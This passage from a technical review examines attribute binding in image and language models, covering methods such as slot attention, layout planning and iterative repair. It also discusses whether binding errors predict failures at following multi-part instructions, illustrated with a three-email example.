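Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but their accuracy figures are for finding and counting objects. They didn't measure how often a model gave one object another's colour. The best sign that pointing reduces interference is that the trained model attended much less to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

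Pointing makes answers longer, since a picture of 50 letters can need 50 entries. Models also have to learn to do it. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL counted extremely badly when given the same instructions to point. The researchers used a program to write the training examples, which is easy for coloured letters, but they think this is unlikely to be feasible for a broad range of tasks. On real photographs, the copy trained to point generalised better than the other, but both struggled even with numbers of objects they had trained on.

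### Slots

Objects can also have separate vectors that exist at the same time, much like Kahneman and Treisman's object files. The best-known method is slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. It works roughly like this:

1. The network starts with a fixed number of vectors, called slots, filled with random values.
2. It compares every patch of the image with every slot and divides the patch among the slots, in shares that add up to 1.
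3. It updates each slot using a weighted average of the patches that went to it.
4. It repeats the last two steps, usually three times in all.
5. A decoder rebuilds the image from the slots, and the errors in the rebuilt image train the whole network.

The slots compete for shares of each image patch. If one slot gets most of a patch of the cup, hardly any of the cup's blue reaches the slot that holds the apple. The network then keeps the slots as a set instead of adding them up, so one vector for a red apple and one for a blue cup remain distinguishable from one for a blue apple and one for a red cup, even if every slot uses the same code for red.

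Someone has to choose the number of slots in advance. Two objects will share a slot if there are too few, and a single object may be split across slots if there are too many. The network also trains without labels for objects, so it may group patches by colour or position instead. The original experiments used simple rendered scenes, and photographs have proved much harder. Slots also suit analysing images better than generating them. A generator with a slot for each object would still need to work out from the prompt which slot should be red.

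### Planning a layout

A language model can do that part of the job, because it is good at working out which adjective goes with which noun in a short sentence. *LLM-grounded Diffusion* (2023) has a language model plan where each object should go before an image generator draws anything. The instructions for the planner, which *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations* (2026) reprints, include a worked example. The request is for a landscape with a green car parked to the left of a blue truck, and a red air balloon and a bird in the sky. The plan gives each object a box, measured in pixels from the top left corner of a picture 512 pixels wide and high:

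| Description | Left edge | Top edge | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a green car | 21 | 281 | 211 | 159 |
| a blue truck | 269 | 283 | 209 | 160 |
| a red air balloon | 66 | 8 | 145 | 135 |
| a bird | 296 | 42 | 143 | 100 |

The right edge of the car's box is at 21 + 211 = 232, 37 pixels before the truck's box begins, so the plan satisfies "to the left of". The bottom edges of the two boxes are at almost the same height, as they should be for vehicles on the same ground. The planner also writes a background description, which must not mention the car, the truck or anything else that has a box.

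The image generator then draws each object separately, using a prompt that mentions only that object and the background. "Green" can't leak onto the truck at this stage because the truck isn't there. The system cuts the four objects out of their unfinished pictures, places them in their boxes in a new picture, and finishes that picture as a whole. The generator needs no extra training, but each picture takes roughly five runs.

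Region-by-region generation keeps the descriptions apart for longer. At each denoising step, the network processes each region with only that region's text, and the system merges the results. With four objects and a background, 28 denoising steps would take 140 runs of the network instead of 28, although runs on small regions can take less compute. *MEPG* (2025) uses a language model to plan the layout, then divides the generation among several specialised image models.

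A generator trained to take the boxes as input uses less computation than one that needs a separate run for each object. *Layout-Conditioned Autoregressive Text-to-Image Generation via Structured Masking* (2025) joins the text for each object to the coordinates of its box, so "green car" and its location enter the network as one unit. This approach requires a training set of pictures in which every object has a box and a description.

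Boxes alone don't prevent mixing. In an example from *AI-T2I* (2026), GLIGEN, a generator that takes boxes as input, drew extra pears outside the boxes. Its attention maps for different words overlapped, as they do in generators without boxes. *MEPG* also lists imprecise control over objects and less realistic pictures as weaknesses of existing layout methods. Some requests don't suit boxes. Under the planner's instructions above, boxes should not overlap, which is awkward for a man in a hat or a cat in a basket.

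### Planning and painting in one model

When one model plans the layout and another generates the picture, any mistake in the plan carries over into the picture. In *Think, Plan, Paint*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained single models to do both. Their system, ATLAS, reasons about the prompt in words, writes a list of labelled boxes, and then generates the picture from the prompt, the reasoning and the boxes. If the prompt asks for six apples, only two of them green, the plan gives each apple a position and a colour.

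The smaller version of ATLAS is based on BAGEL. The researchers also trained versions without the reasoning or without the plan. They tested all of them on T2I-CompBench, with a large Qwen model as the judge.

| Version | Colour | Counts | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 91.1 | 70.8 | 78.3 |
| ATLAS | 97.1 | 83.4 | 86.0 |
| ATLAS without reasoning | 97.3 | 62.3 | 75.2 |
| ATLAS without the plan | 92.4 | 61.1 | 80.8 |

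The plan added about 5 points to the colour score, and the reasoning added nothing. This makes sense because a list of boxes records which colour goes with which object, while reasoning matters more for deciding how many objects there are and where they go. The plan's 22-point effect on counts is probably overstated, since the version without it did worse than the original BAGEL. The training data on understanding pictures also helped with colour, as leaving it out lowered the score to 91.3. The same Qwen model wrote the boxes and reasoning for the training data and judged the results, so ATLAS may have learned some of that model's tendencies.

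Plans are often wrong when the request is complicated. For the researchers' own set of prompts with several linked relations, the smaller model's plans scored 48.7 out of 100 on a rule-based check, and those of an 80-billion-parameter version scored 73.9. But a person can inspect and correct a plan. When the researchers moved an object's box to a neighbouring position, the smaller model drew the object in the new place about 90% of the time.

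### Checking and repairing

A system can also let the generator make mistakes, look for them and fix them. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, do this with a written list of requirements. For "three red cups to the left of four blue bowls", the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. A vision language model turns the prompt into a list: three cups, cups are red, four bowls, bowls are blue, cups are left of bowls. The list stays the same from then on.
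2. The model also writes up to eight rewordings of the prompt, and the image generator draws a picture from one of them.
3. A detector outlines the cups and bowls so that a program can count them and compare their positions. To check colours, the system crops the picture to each object and has SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, compare the crop with descriptions such as "a photo of a red cup". The lowest score counts, so one blue cup among three can fail the check.
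4. The system marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or uncertain. It stops if all of them are satisfied.
5. Otherwise it edits the picture or starts a new one. It edits to add a missing cup or, once the number of cups is right, to change their colour. If the cups are on the wrong side, it usually draws a new picture from another rewording.

The system can make up to 32 pictures, including edits. If none of them passes, it returns the best one.

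The table compares EPIC's scores on GenEval 2 with those of a single image from the same generator, FLUX.2 klein, and those of RAISE, an earlier system that revises its list of requirements after each round.

| | One picture | RAISE | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 34.2 | 52.2 | 71.5 |
| Objects | 95.8 | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| Attributes | 88.9 | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| Counts | 57.6 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
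| Positions | 75.1 | 86.6 | 81.1 |
| Verbs | 37.6 | 46.4 | 41.6 |
| Pictures made per prompt | 1 | 19.8 | 13.6 |
| Seconds per prompt | 4.3 | 718.4 | 175.6 |

EPIC more than doubled the geometric mean, and its advantage held on long prompts. On prompts with ten atoms, it raised the score from 17 to 48. But nearly all of its improvement came from counts. RAISE did better on every other kind of atom, including attributes, so EPIC's higher overall score isn't evidence that it is better at binding. The generator also already got 89% of attributes right, which left little room for improvement. *EvoGen-Harness* gained more on attributes with FLUX.1-dev, which made more errors to begin with.

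EPIC took about 41 times as much computing time as generating a single picture. Using that time only to generate more pictures would have achieved much less, since making 32 and having another model choose the best gave a geometric mean of only 41.6. Removing the rewordings from EPIC lowered its score the most, to 59.7. Choosing at random what to fix and how lowered it to 65.9.

EPIC depends on turning the prompt into a correct list, which is easy with GenEval 2's template prompts. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, review the lists. It rated 97.6% of those for GenEval 2 as complete, compared with 73.5% for DrawBench, whose prompts are more varied. Some of the faulty lists attached a requirement to the wrong object. A binding error in the list is worse than one in the picture, because it makes the system keep rejecting correct pictures.

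The checks also failed to confirm about 38% of the requirements that a picture met, which leads to unnecessary repairs. When a check marked a requirement as satisfied, it was right 92% of the time.

EPIC helped little or not at all on prompts in ordinary language. It raised the average score on 600 such prompts from 81.1% to 83.3%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On DrawBench, people showed no clear preference between EPIC's pictures and those of any other method, either for quality or for matching the prompt.

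### Repairs by the model that made the mistake

EPIC needs a detector, a language model and several other tools. In *FiRe*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a single model, based on Janus-Pro-7B, to do all the work. If the prompt asks for a pink oven and the picture shows a white one, the model lists "oven, pink" as a requirement, generates and answers a question about whether the oven is pink, writes an instruction to change the colour and edits the picture.

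On GenEval, two rounds of correction raised the model's accuracy on counting from 59% to 72%, but its accuracy on two-colour prompts stayed at 77%. Training had already raised that figure from Janus-Pro's 66%. The model may have been unable to detect or repair the remaining colour errors, and mistakes in GenEval itself may account for some of them. On GenEval++, a harder benchmark, correction did raise the colour score, from 62.5% to 77.5%.

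Checking requirements one by one seems to help a little. After two corrections, a version of the model that did this scored 44.0% on GenEval++, compared with 40.7% for one trained without the list and the separate questions.

### Drawing by writing code

Instead of giving a plan to an image generator, a language model can write a program that draws the picture. *GenOlympiad* tested this with two OpenAI models. Each had to write a single web page containing the instructions for drawing the scene. In one common format, SVG, a very plain red apple and blue cup would look like this:

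```
<circle id="apple" cx="150" cy="250" r="60" fill="red"/>
<rect id="cup" x="300" y="190" width="90" height="120" fill="blue"/>
```

Each line names one object and gives its place, size and colour. The program that displays the page paints only that shape in that colour, so red can't spread from the apple to the cup or the tablecloth. The language model has to choose a colour for each line, and with two objects it will rarely choose the wrong one. More realistic drawings need many shapes for each object. For a cup, the code might have to specify a suitable blue for the handle, the rim and the shadow.

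On *GenOlympiad*, under strict marking, which requires a picture to meet every condition, GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5 by writing code and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5, compared with Nano Banana Pro's 23.9. These scores are weak evidence for explicit binding because the benchmark is a poor test of binding. Its 801 prompts cover nine areas, including physics, sheet music, chemical structures and text, but not attribute binding. A typical task is to draw 23 dice that add up to 131.

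The benchmark's creators rejected a prompt that would have tested binding. It described eight objects, including a red cup, a blue book, a green ball and a yellow box, with a relation for each. GPT-Image-2 drew the scene correctly, so they used the prompt as an example of a task that was too easy. The area of the final benchmark closest to binding may be long-range consistency, which includes keeping each character's hat and clothes the same throughout a comic. GPT-6 Astra led Nano Banana Pro by only 5.6 points in that area, compared with 16.6 overall.

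The comparison also favours the coding models. They could search the web for facts, which helps with prompts about real places or current events. In addition, the prompts were selected for their difficulty for five image models, and no coding models were used in the selection.

When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the image model's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, not far below the 37.5 that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved with code. Much of the coding models' advantage therefore probably comes from working out what the picture should contain. The score rose most on prompts that require a calculation, such as the one about the dice, going from 6.5 to 55.8, but it fell from 18.4 to 12.5 on spatial and 3D prompts. The gain also depends on the rewriter, since PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built for rewriting prompts, raised the overall score only to 15.1.

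Pictures drawn by code also tend to look worse. On a ten-point scale for visual appeal, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, both coding models scored 4.61, Nano Banana Pro 5.08 and GPT-Image-2.5 5.51. The difference may not matter for a diagram or chart, but a few correctly coloured shapes don't meet a request for a photograph of an apple and a cup.

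## What a binding failure shows about following specifications

It is tempting to take a blue apple next to a red cup as a sign that a model can't follow detailed instructions of any kind. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The model can meet each requirement alone. It can draw a red apple, and it can draw a blue cup.
2. When a prompt combines the requirements, the model gives some of them to the wrong object.
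3. So the model has no reliable, general way to keep track of what goes with what.
4. Other specifications, such as instructions for writing to several people, need the same ability.
5. So the model is likely to fail at those too.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is easy to check, and it mostly holds for colours, since even Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually coloured a single object correctly. It is doubtful for materials, because Stable Diffusion 2 often couldn't recognise them even when the object was alone. If a model can't make anything look like rubber, we can't learn anything about binding from the plastic ball it produces when asked for a rubber one.

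The second premise depends on the model and the prompt. Good image models from 2024 passed over 90% of colour-binding prompts in *FineGRAIN*, though newer models still mix up attributes in longer prompts. Some wrong colours also come from learned expectations.

The third step goes wrong if "no reliable way" is read as "no way at all". A model that gets 80% on both a prompt and its swapped version must be using the pairing, even though it fails a fifth of the time. The word "general" is also doubtful. Khan and colleagues' training improved results for colours but hardly changed those for textures and shapes, so fixing one kind of attribute doesn't necessarily fix the others.

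The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because an image generator has to apply "red" to the right patches of a picture, while a language model has to choose the right words one after another. A direct test would give a system that both draws and writes the same kind of task in each medium, such as drawing three cups that differ in colour, material and size, and writing three emails that differ in tone, length and language. If improving the system at one task also improved it at the other, the premise would look much stronger.

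### Systematicity

The worry behind this argument predates image generators. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. A mind that builds both thoughts from the same parts, using the same rules, is automatically systematic, but a neural network could learn one sentence without the other, like a tourist who has memorised lines from a phrase book.

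Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in the design of networks explained why people are always systematic. They didn't claim that a network could never be systematic, but they thought that a network with reusable parts and rules for combining them would just be one way to build a symbolic system.

One reply was Smolensky's tensor products, which let a network store John as the one who loves and the girl as the one who is loved, without a separate symbol for each. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product aren't present in it the way words are in a sentence, so those parts can't explain what the network does next.

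Other researchers agreed that networks lacked systematicity but thought better designs could provide it. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue that the binding problem explains why networks of the time generalised poorly. In their view, a network's design and weights largely fix how information flows through it, so it can't join pieces of information as the situation requires. It needs to separate its input into objects, keep their representations apart and combine them in new ways. They wanted to build these abilities into networks rather than attach a symbolic program to them.

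Evidence from language models has since weakened the pessimistic part of this view. The models developed binding IDs in training without anyone designing them, and changing these IDs changes the models' answers. But having binding IDs doesn't make the models fully systematic. In Bogdan and Lindsey's tests, large models including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B regularly failed when one mention of "food" had to be linked to two people. Even a score of 75% doesn't mean much there, because a model could reach it by storing one pairing for each object and guessing the other. This kind of failure fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, though people probably find those sentences hard too.

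### Early verdicts on DALL-E 2

*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) tested OpenAI's then-new model on fourteen difficult captions, with ten images for each. Five captions produced at least one completely correct image, but none produced ten. The model usually included a requested feature somewhere in the image, but "not necessarily on the correct object". None of the ten images was correct for the caption describing a red ball on a blue pyramid, with the pyramid behind a car and the car above a toaster.

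Marcus and colleagues called their conclusions tentative. They also pointed out that the right standard depends on how a model is used. An artist can choose the best of ten pictures, but a safety-critical system has to meet a much higher standard.

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) ran a larger test of 15 relations, including "on", "under" and "helping". They wrote five prompts for each relation, collected 18 images per prompt and asked 169 people which images matched the prompt. On average, people judged that 22% of the images matched, with 17% for relations between objects and 28% for prompts where a person, animal or robot was doing something.

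DALL-E 2's success depended heavily on the objects in the prompt. People accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". The model could draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that even its correct pictures probably came from familiar scenes in the training data rather than from an understanding of "in" or "on". They suggested a qualitative gap between what the model had learned and what infants seem to know.

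Later models overturned the broader reading of these results, that image generators of this kind can't handle relations. Much of the gap that had seemed qualitative was a matter of degree. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) found that DALL-E 3 was better than DALL-E 2, though still unreliable with many objects and relations. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got most positions and verbs right on GenEval 2, despite the benchmark's unusual combinations of objects. GPT-Image-2 drew the eight-object scene that *GenOlympiad* rejected as too easy.

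The explanation based on training data has held up better. In 2025, when Malakouti and Kovashka asked DALL-E 3 for a mouse chasing a cat, it still tended to draw a cat chasing a mouse.

### Objections to the inference

People make binding errors too. Treisman and Schmidt's volunteers often reported a letter in another letter's colour, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't follow a recipe. The errors mostly disappear when people can look at one thing at a time. For a fair comparison, we should also let a model work through the objects separately and check its output. Errors that remain are much better evidence of a general weakness than errors in a first attempt.

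A model may also have an ability and fail to use it. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that probes could still recover the right pairing in some cases where a language model answered wrongly, which suggests the model had stored it. But the answer is still wrong for anyone relying on it, so this objection weakens conclusions about what a model represents more than conclusions about whether it is safe to trust.

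If training data explains an error, the error is evidence about how models handle unfamiliar combinations, not about how they follow specifications in general. A model asked for a carrot of another color may draw an orange one because it has seen so many orange carrots. An instruction to write to Alex in French doesn't conflict with any such association, because Alex has no usual language. But training data can also explain successes, as Conwell and Ullman argued. A model that correctly draws an orange carrot and a green cucumber may not have used the pairing in the prompt at all.

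Finally, a system may interpret the request correctly but draw it wrong. Many systems use a language model to interpret the request and a separate component to make the picture. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 on *GenOlympiad*, the image model's score more than doubled, so a language model can work out things that the image model doesn't. BAGEL could also usually identify the wrong colours in its own pictures. One check is to have the system list which attribute belongs to which object before it draws. If the list is right but the picture is wrong, the picture is poor evidence of how the system would follow instructions for writing.

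### Many instructions for one text

Language models get worse at following instructions when given many at once. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) combined up to ten rules about the form of an answer. The IFScale benchmark asked for a business report containing up to 500 required words. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined up to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked the answers with a program. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested 10 to 160 rules and varied their format and position in the prompt. Some of the results below come from a review in Kutomanov (2026), *Instruction Capacity*.

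| Test | Most instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *When Instructions Multiply* | 10 | GPT-4o followed every instruction 94% of the time with one and 21% with ten |
| Vasileva | 12 | 15 models met every constraint 71% of the time with one and 6% with eight |
| *Prompt Design at Scale* | 160 | By 80 rules, almost no answer from any of five models was free of violations |
| IFScale | 500 | The best of 20 models included 68% of the words |

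Much of this is due to compounding. When GPT-4o was given ten instructions, it still followed 85% of them individually. If each success were independent, it would follow all ten about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), close to the actual 21%.

Each instruction can also become harder to follow as others are added. The models in Vasileva's test met 71% of constraints given alone but only 41% when there were eight. Vasileva argues that interference between particular pairs of constraints isn't the cause, because failures were nearly independent once the number of constraints was fixed. That finding is still compatible with every extra constraint making all the others a little harder to meet.

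The best model, GPT-5.5, met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Planning the answer first didn't help, and correcting the answer or making five attempts allowed only one or two more constraints.

However, these tests provide almost no evidence about binding, because every instruction applies to the same text. If a required word is missing from a report, the model hasn't put it in another report by mistake. At high densities, most of the errors on IFScale were omissions. The sharpest drop in *When Instructions Multiply* was for a limit on the length of each line of code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the limit 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time with five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. Some of the other rules may have made the lines longer, and there was no second program to which the models could have wrongly applied the limit.

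### Instructions for different items

A test of binding needs instructions that apply to different things. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) come close by asking a model to write a document from an outline with separate constraints for each section. In one task, about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The benchmark has 784 tasks, with up to 80 constraints each.

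GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 on tasks where each constraint applied to a particular section, and Kimi K3 scored 0.95. When the constraints applied to the whole document, their scores fell to 0.71 and 0.84, respectively. The number of constraints can't explain the drop, because the whole-document tasks had about a tenth as many. If keeping constraints attached to the right section were the main difficulty, we'd expect both models to score lower on the section tasks.

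Goldstein and colleagues also kept the number of constraints on one section the same while adding constraints to other sections. The section's score fell by 5.5% per step for the small model GPT-5 nano, but by only 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8. So in weaker models, instructions for one section affect another. But each constraint is scored only as a pass or a fail, so a history section that should be in German gets the same score whether it's in English or in a language meant for the next section.

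Checking the documents raised a similar problem. Given a whole document and one section's requirement, the judge, Gemma 4 31B, caught only 10 of the 78 failures that people had found. It caught 33 when given only the relevant part of the document. For much the same reason, GenEval crops pictures to one object before checking the colour.

*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, that instructions for part of an answer are harder to follow than instructions for all of it. The two papers probably cover different kinds of parts. A section with a heading is easy to find, but *ScopeIF* includes targets such as the last sentence of every paragraph, and rules that link several parts, such as making each paragraph longer than the one before.

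One method divides an instruction into a scope (which part it governs), a target (what to measure) and a range (which values are allowed). This gives a convenient test for binding errors in text. A model has made a binding error if it applies the right target and range to the wrong scope.

Kutomanov's own, simpler experiment had GPT-4o mini rewrite meaningless text using between 1 and 256 rules, such as replacing every "lake" with "stone". Across 642,430 replacements, the model could handle about 37 rules at 95% accuracy under otherwise easy conditions, but only about 18 when every word needed replacing. With eight rules, it got nearly everything right in a text with 64 different words, but only about half right in a shorter text containing only the eight words to replace.

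This design could clearly separate binding errors from omissions, because the replacement words never occur in the original text. Replacing "lake" with another rule's word would be a binding error, while leaving "lake" unchanged would be an omission. The accuracy figures count both as wrong.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) sorts errors by type. The models read a stream of changing values for 46 categories, such as visual art and musical instruments, then had to recall the first or latest value of each. Only 0.6 to 0.7% of errors used a value from another category. The test makes such swaps unlikely, because "harpsichord" is an implausible answer for visual art, so the low rate is weak evidence of good binding. About half of the errors gave a value from the right category but the wrong point in the stream. The equivalent error with a specification is following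 an instruction that the user has since changed.

Items can also affect one another without swapping attributes. *Judged in Company* (2026) had models grade several items in one prompt. Regrouping the items at random changed about one decision in seven for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and one in ten for models with 14 to 32 billion. If an answer gets a harsher grade because of its neighbours, that is interference, but it is a binding error only if the grade belonged to another answer.

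### An example with three emails

Suppose a user asks a model to tell three colleagues that a meeting has moved to Thursday, and gives these requirements:

| Recipient | Tone | Length | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | formal | about 50 words | French |
| Kim | friendly | about 100 words | German |
| Sam | apologetic | about 200 words | Spanish |

The names don't suggest a language, so learned expectations shouldn't help much. If the model kept the nine values but lost all the pairings, it could arrange each column in six ways and the whole table in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Guessing would get the whole table right less than 0.5% of the time. The next table shows how to interpret some possible mistakes.

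| What the model does | Kind of error | Does it support the inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to Alex in German and Kim in French | Swap | Yes |
| Writes to both Alex and Kim in French | Probably leakage | Yes, if it keeps happening when the languages change |
| Writes all three emails in English | Omission | No |
| Never writes to Sam | Omission | No |
| Writes 70 words to Alex | Poor control of length | No |
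| Writes 100 words to Alex | Unclear | Only if Alex's length follows Kim's when Kim's changes |
| Makes Sam's email friendly but not apologetic | Unclear | Weakly, because tone is hard to judge |

Language is the best of the three attributes for this test, because a program can recognise it and a German email is unlikely to be a failed attempt at French. Length is harder to interpret, because a model that tends to write too much could give Alex 100 words without any influence from Kim.

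An assistant that sends the emails itself can also email the wrong Alex. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) uses the term "entity binding failure" for cases where an agent chooses the right tool but applies it to the wrong person or project. If the address book has two people called Alex and the request doesn't say which, the problem is ambiguity. The mistake is the kind of binding error that would support the inference only if the request identified both people and the agent swapped their instructions.

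A user can test the first premise by requesting each email separately. The user can then request all three together many times, varying the values so that each recipient gets each language, length and tone equally often. If the model succeeds with the separate emails but keeps swapping values when it writes all three, that supports the inference, at least for that model and that kind of request. Asking the model to fill in the table before it writes would help locate the problem. A wrong table means the model misread the request or lost the pairings early, while a correct table followed by wrong emails points to a failure during writing.

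It also matters whether values move separately or together. If Kim receives the formal 50-word French email meant for Alex, and Alex receives the friendly 100-word German one meant for Kim, all six values are in the wrong place, but the model has kept each set of three intact and made a single mistake about the names. If only the languages are swapped, the model has failed to keep each person's requirements together, which is closer to what happens when the apple turns blue.
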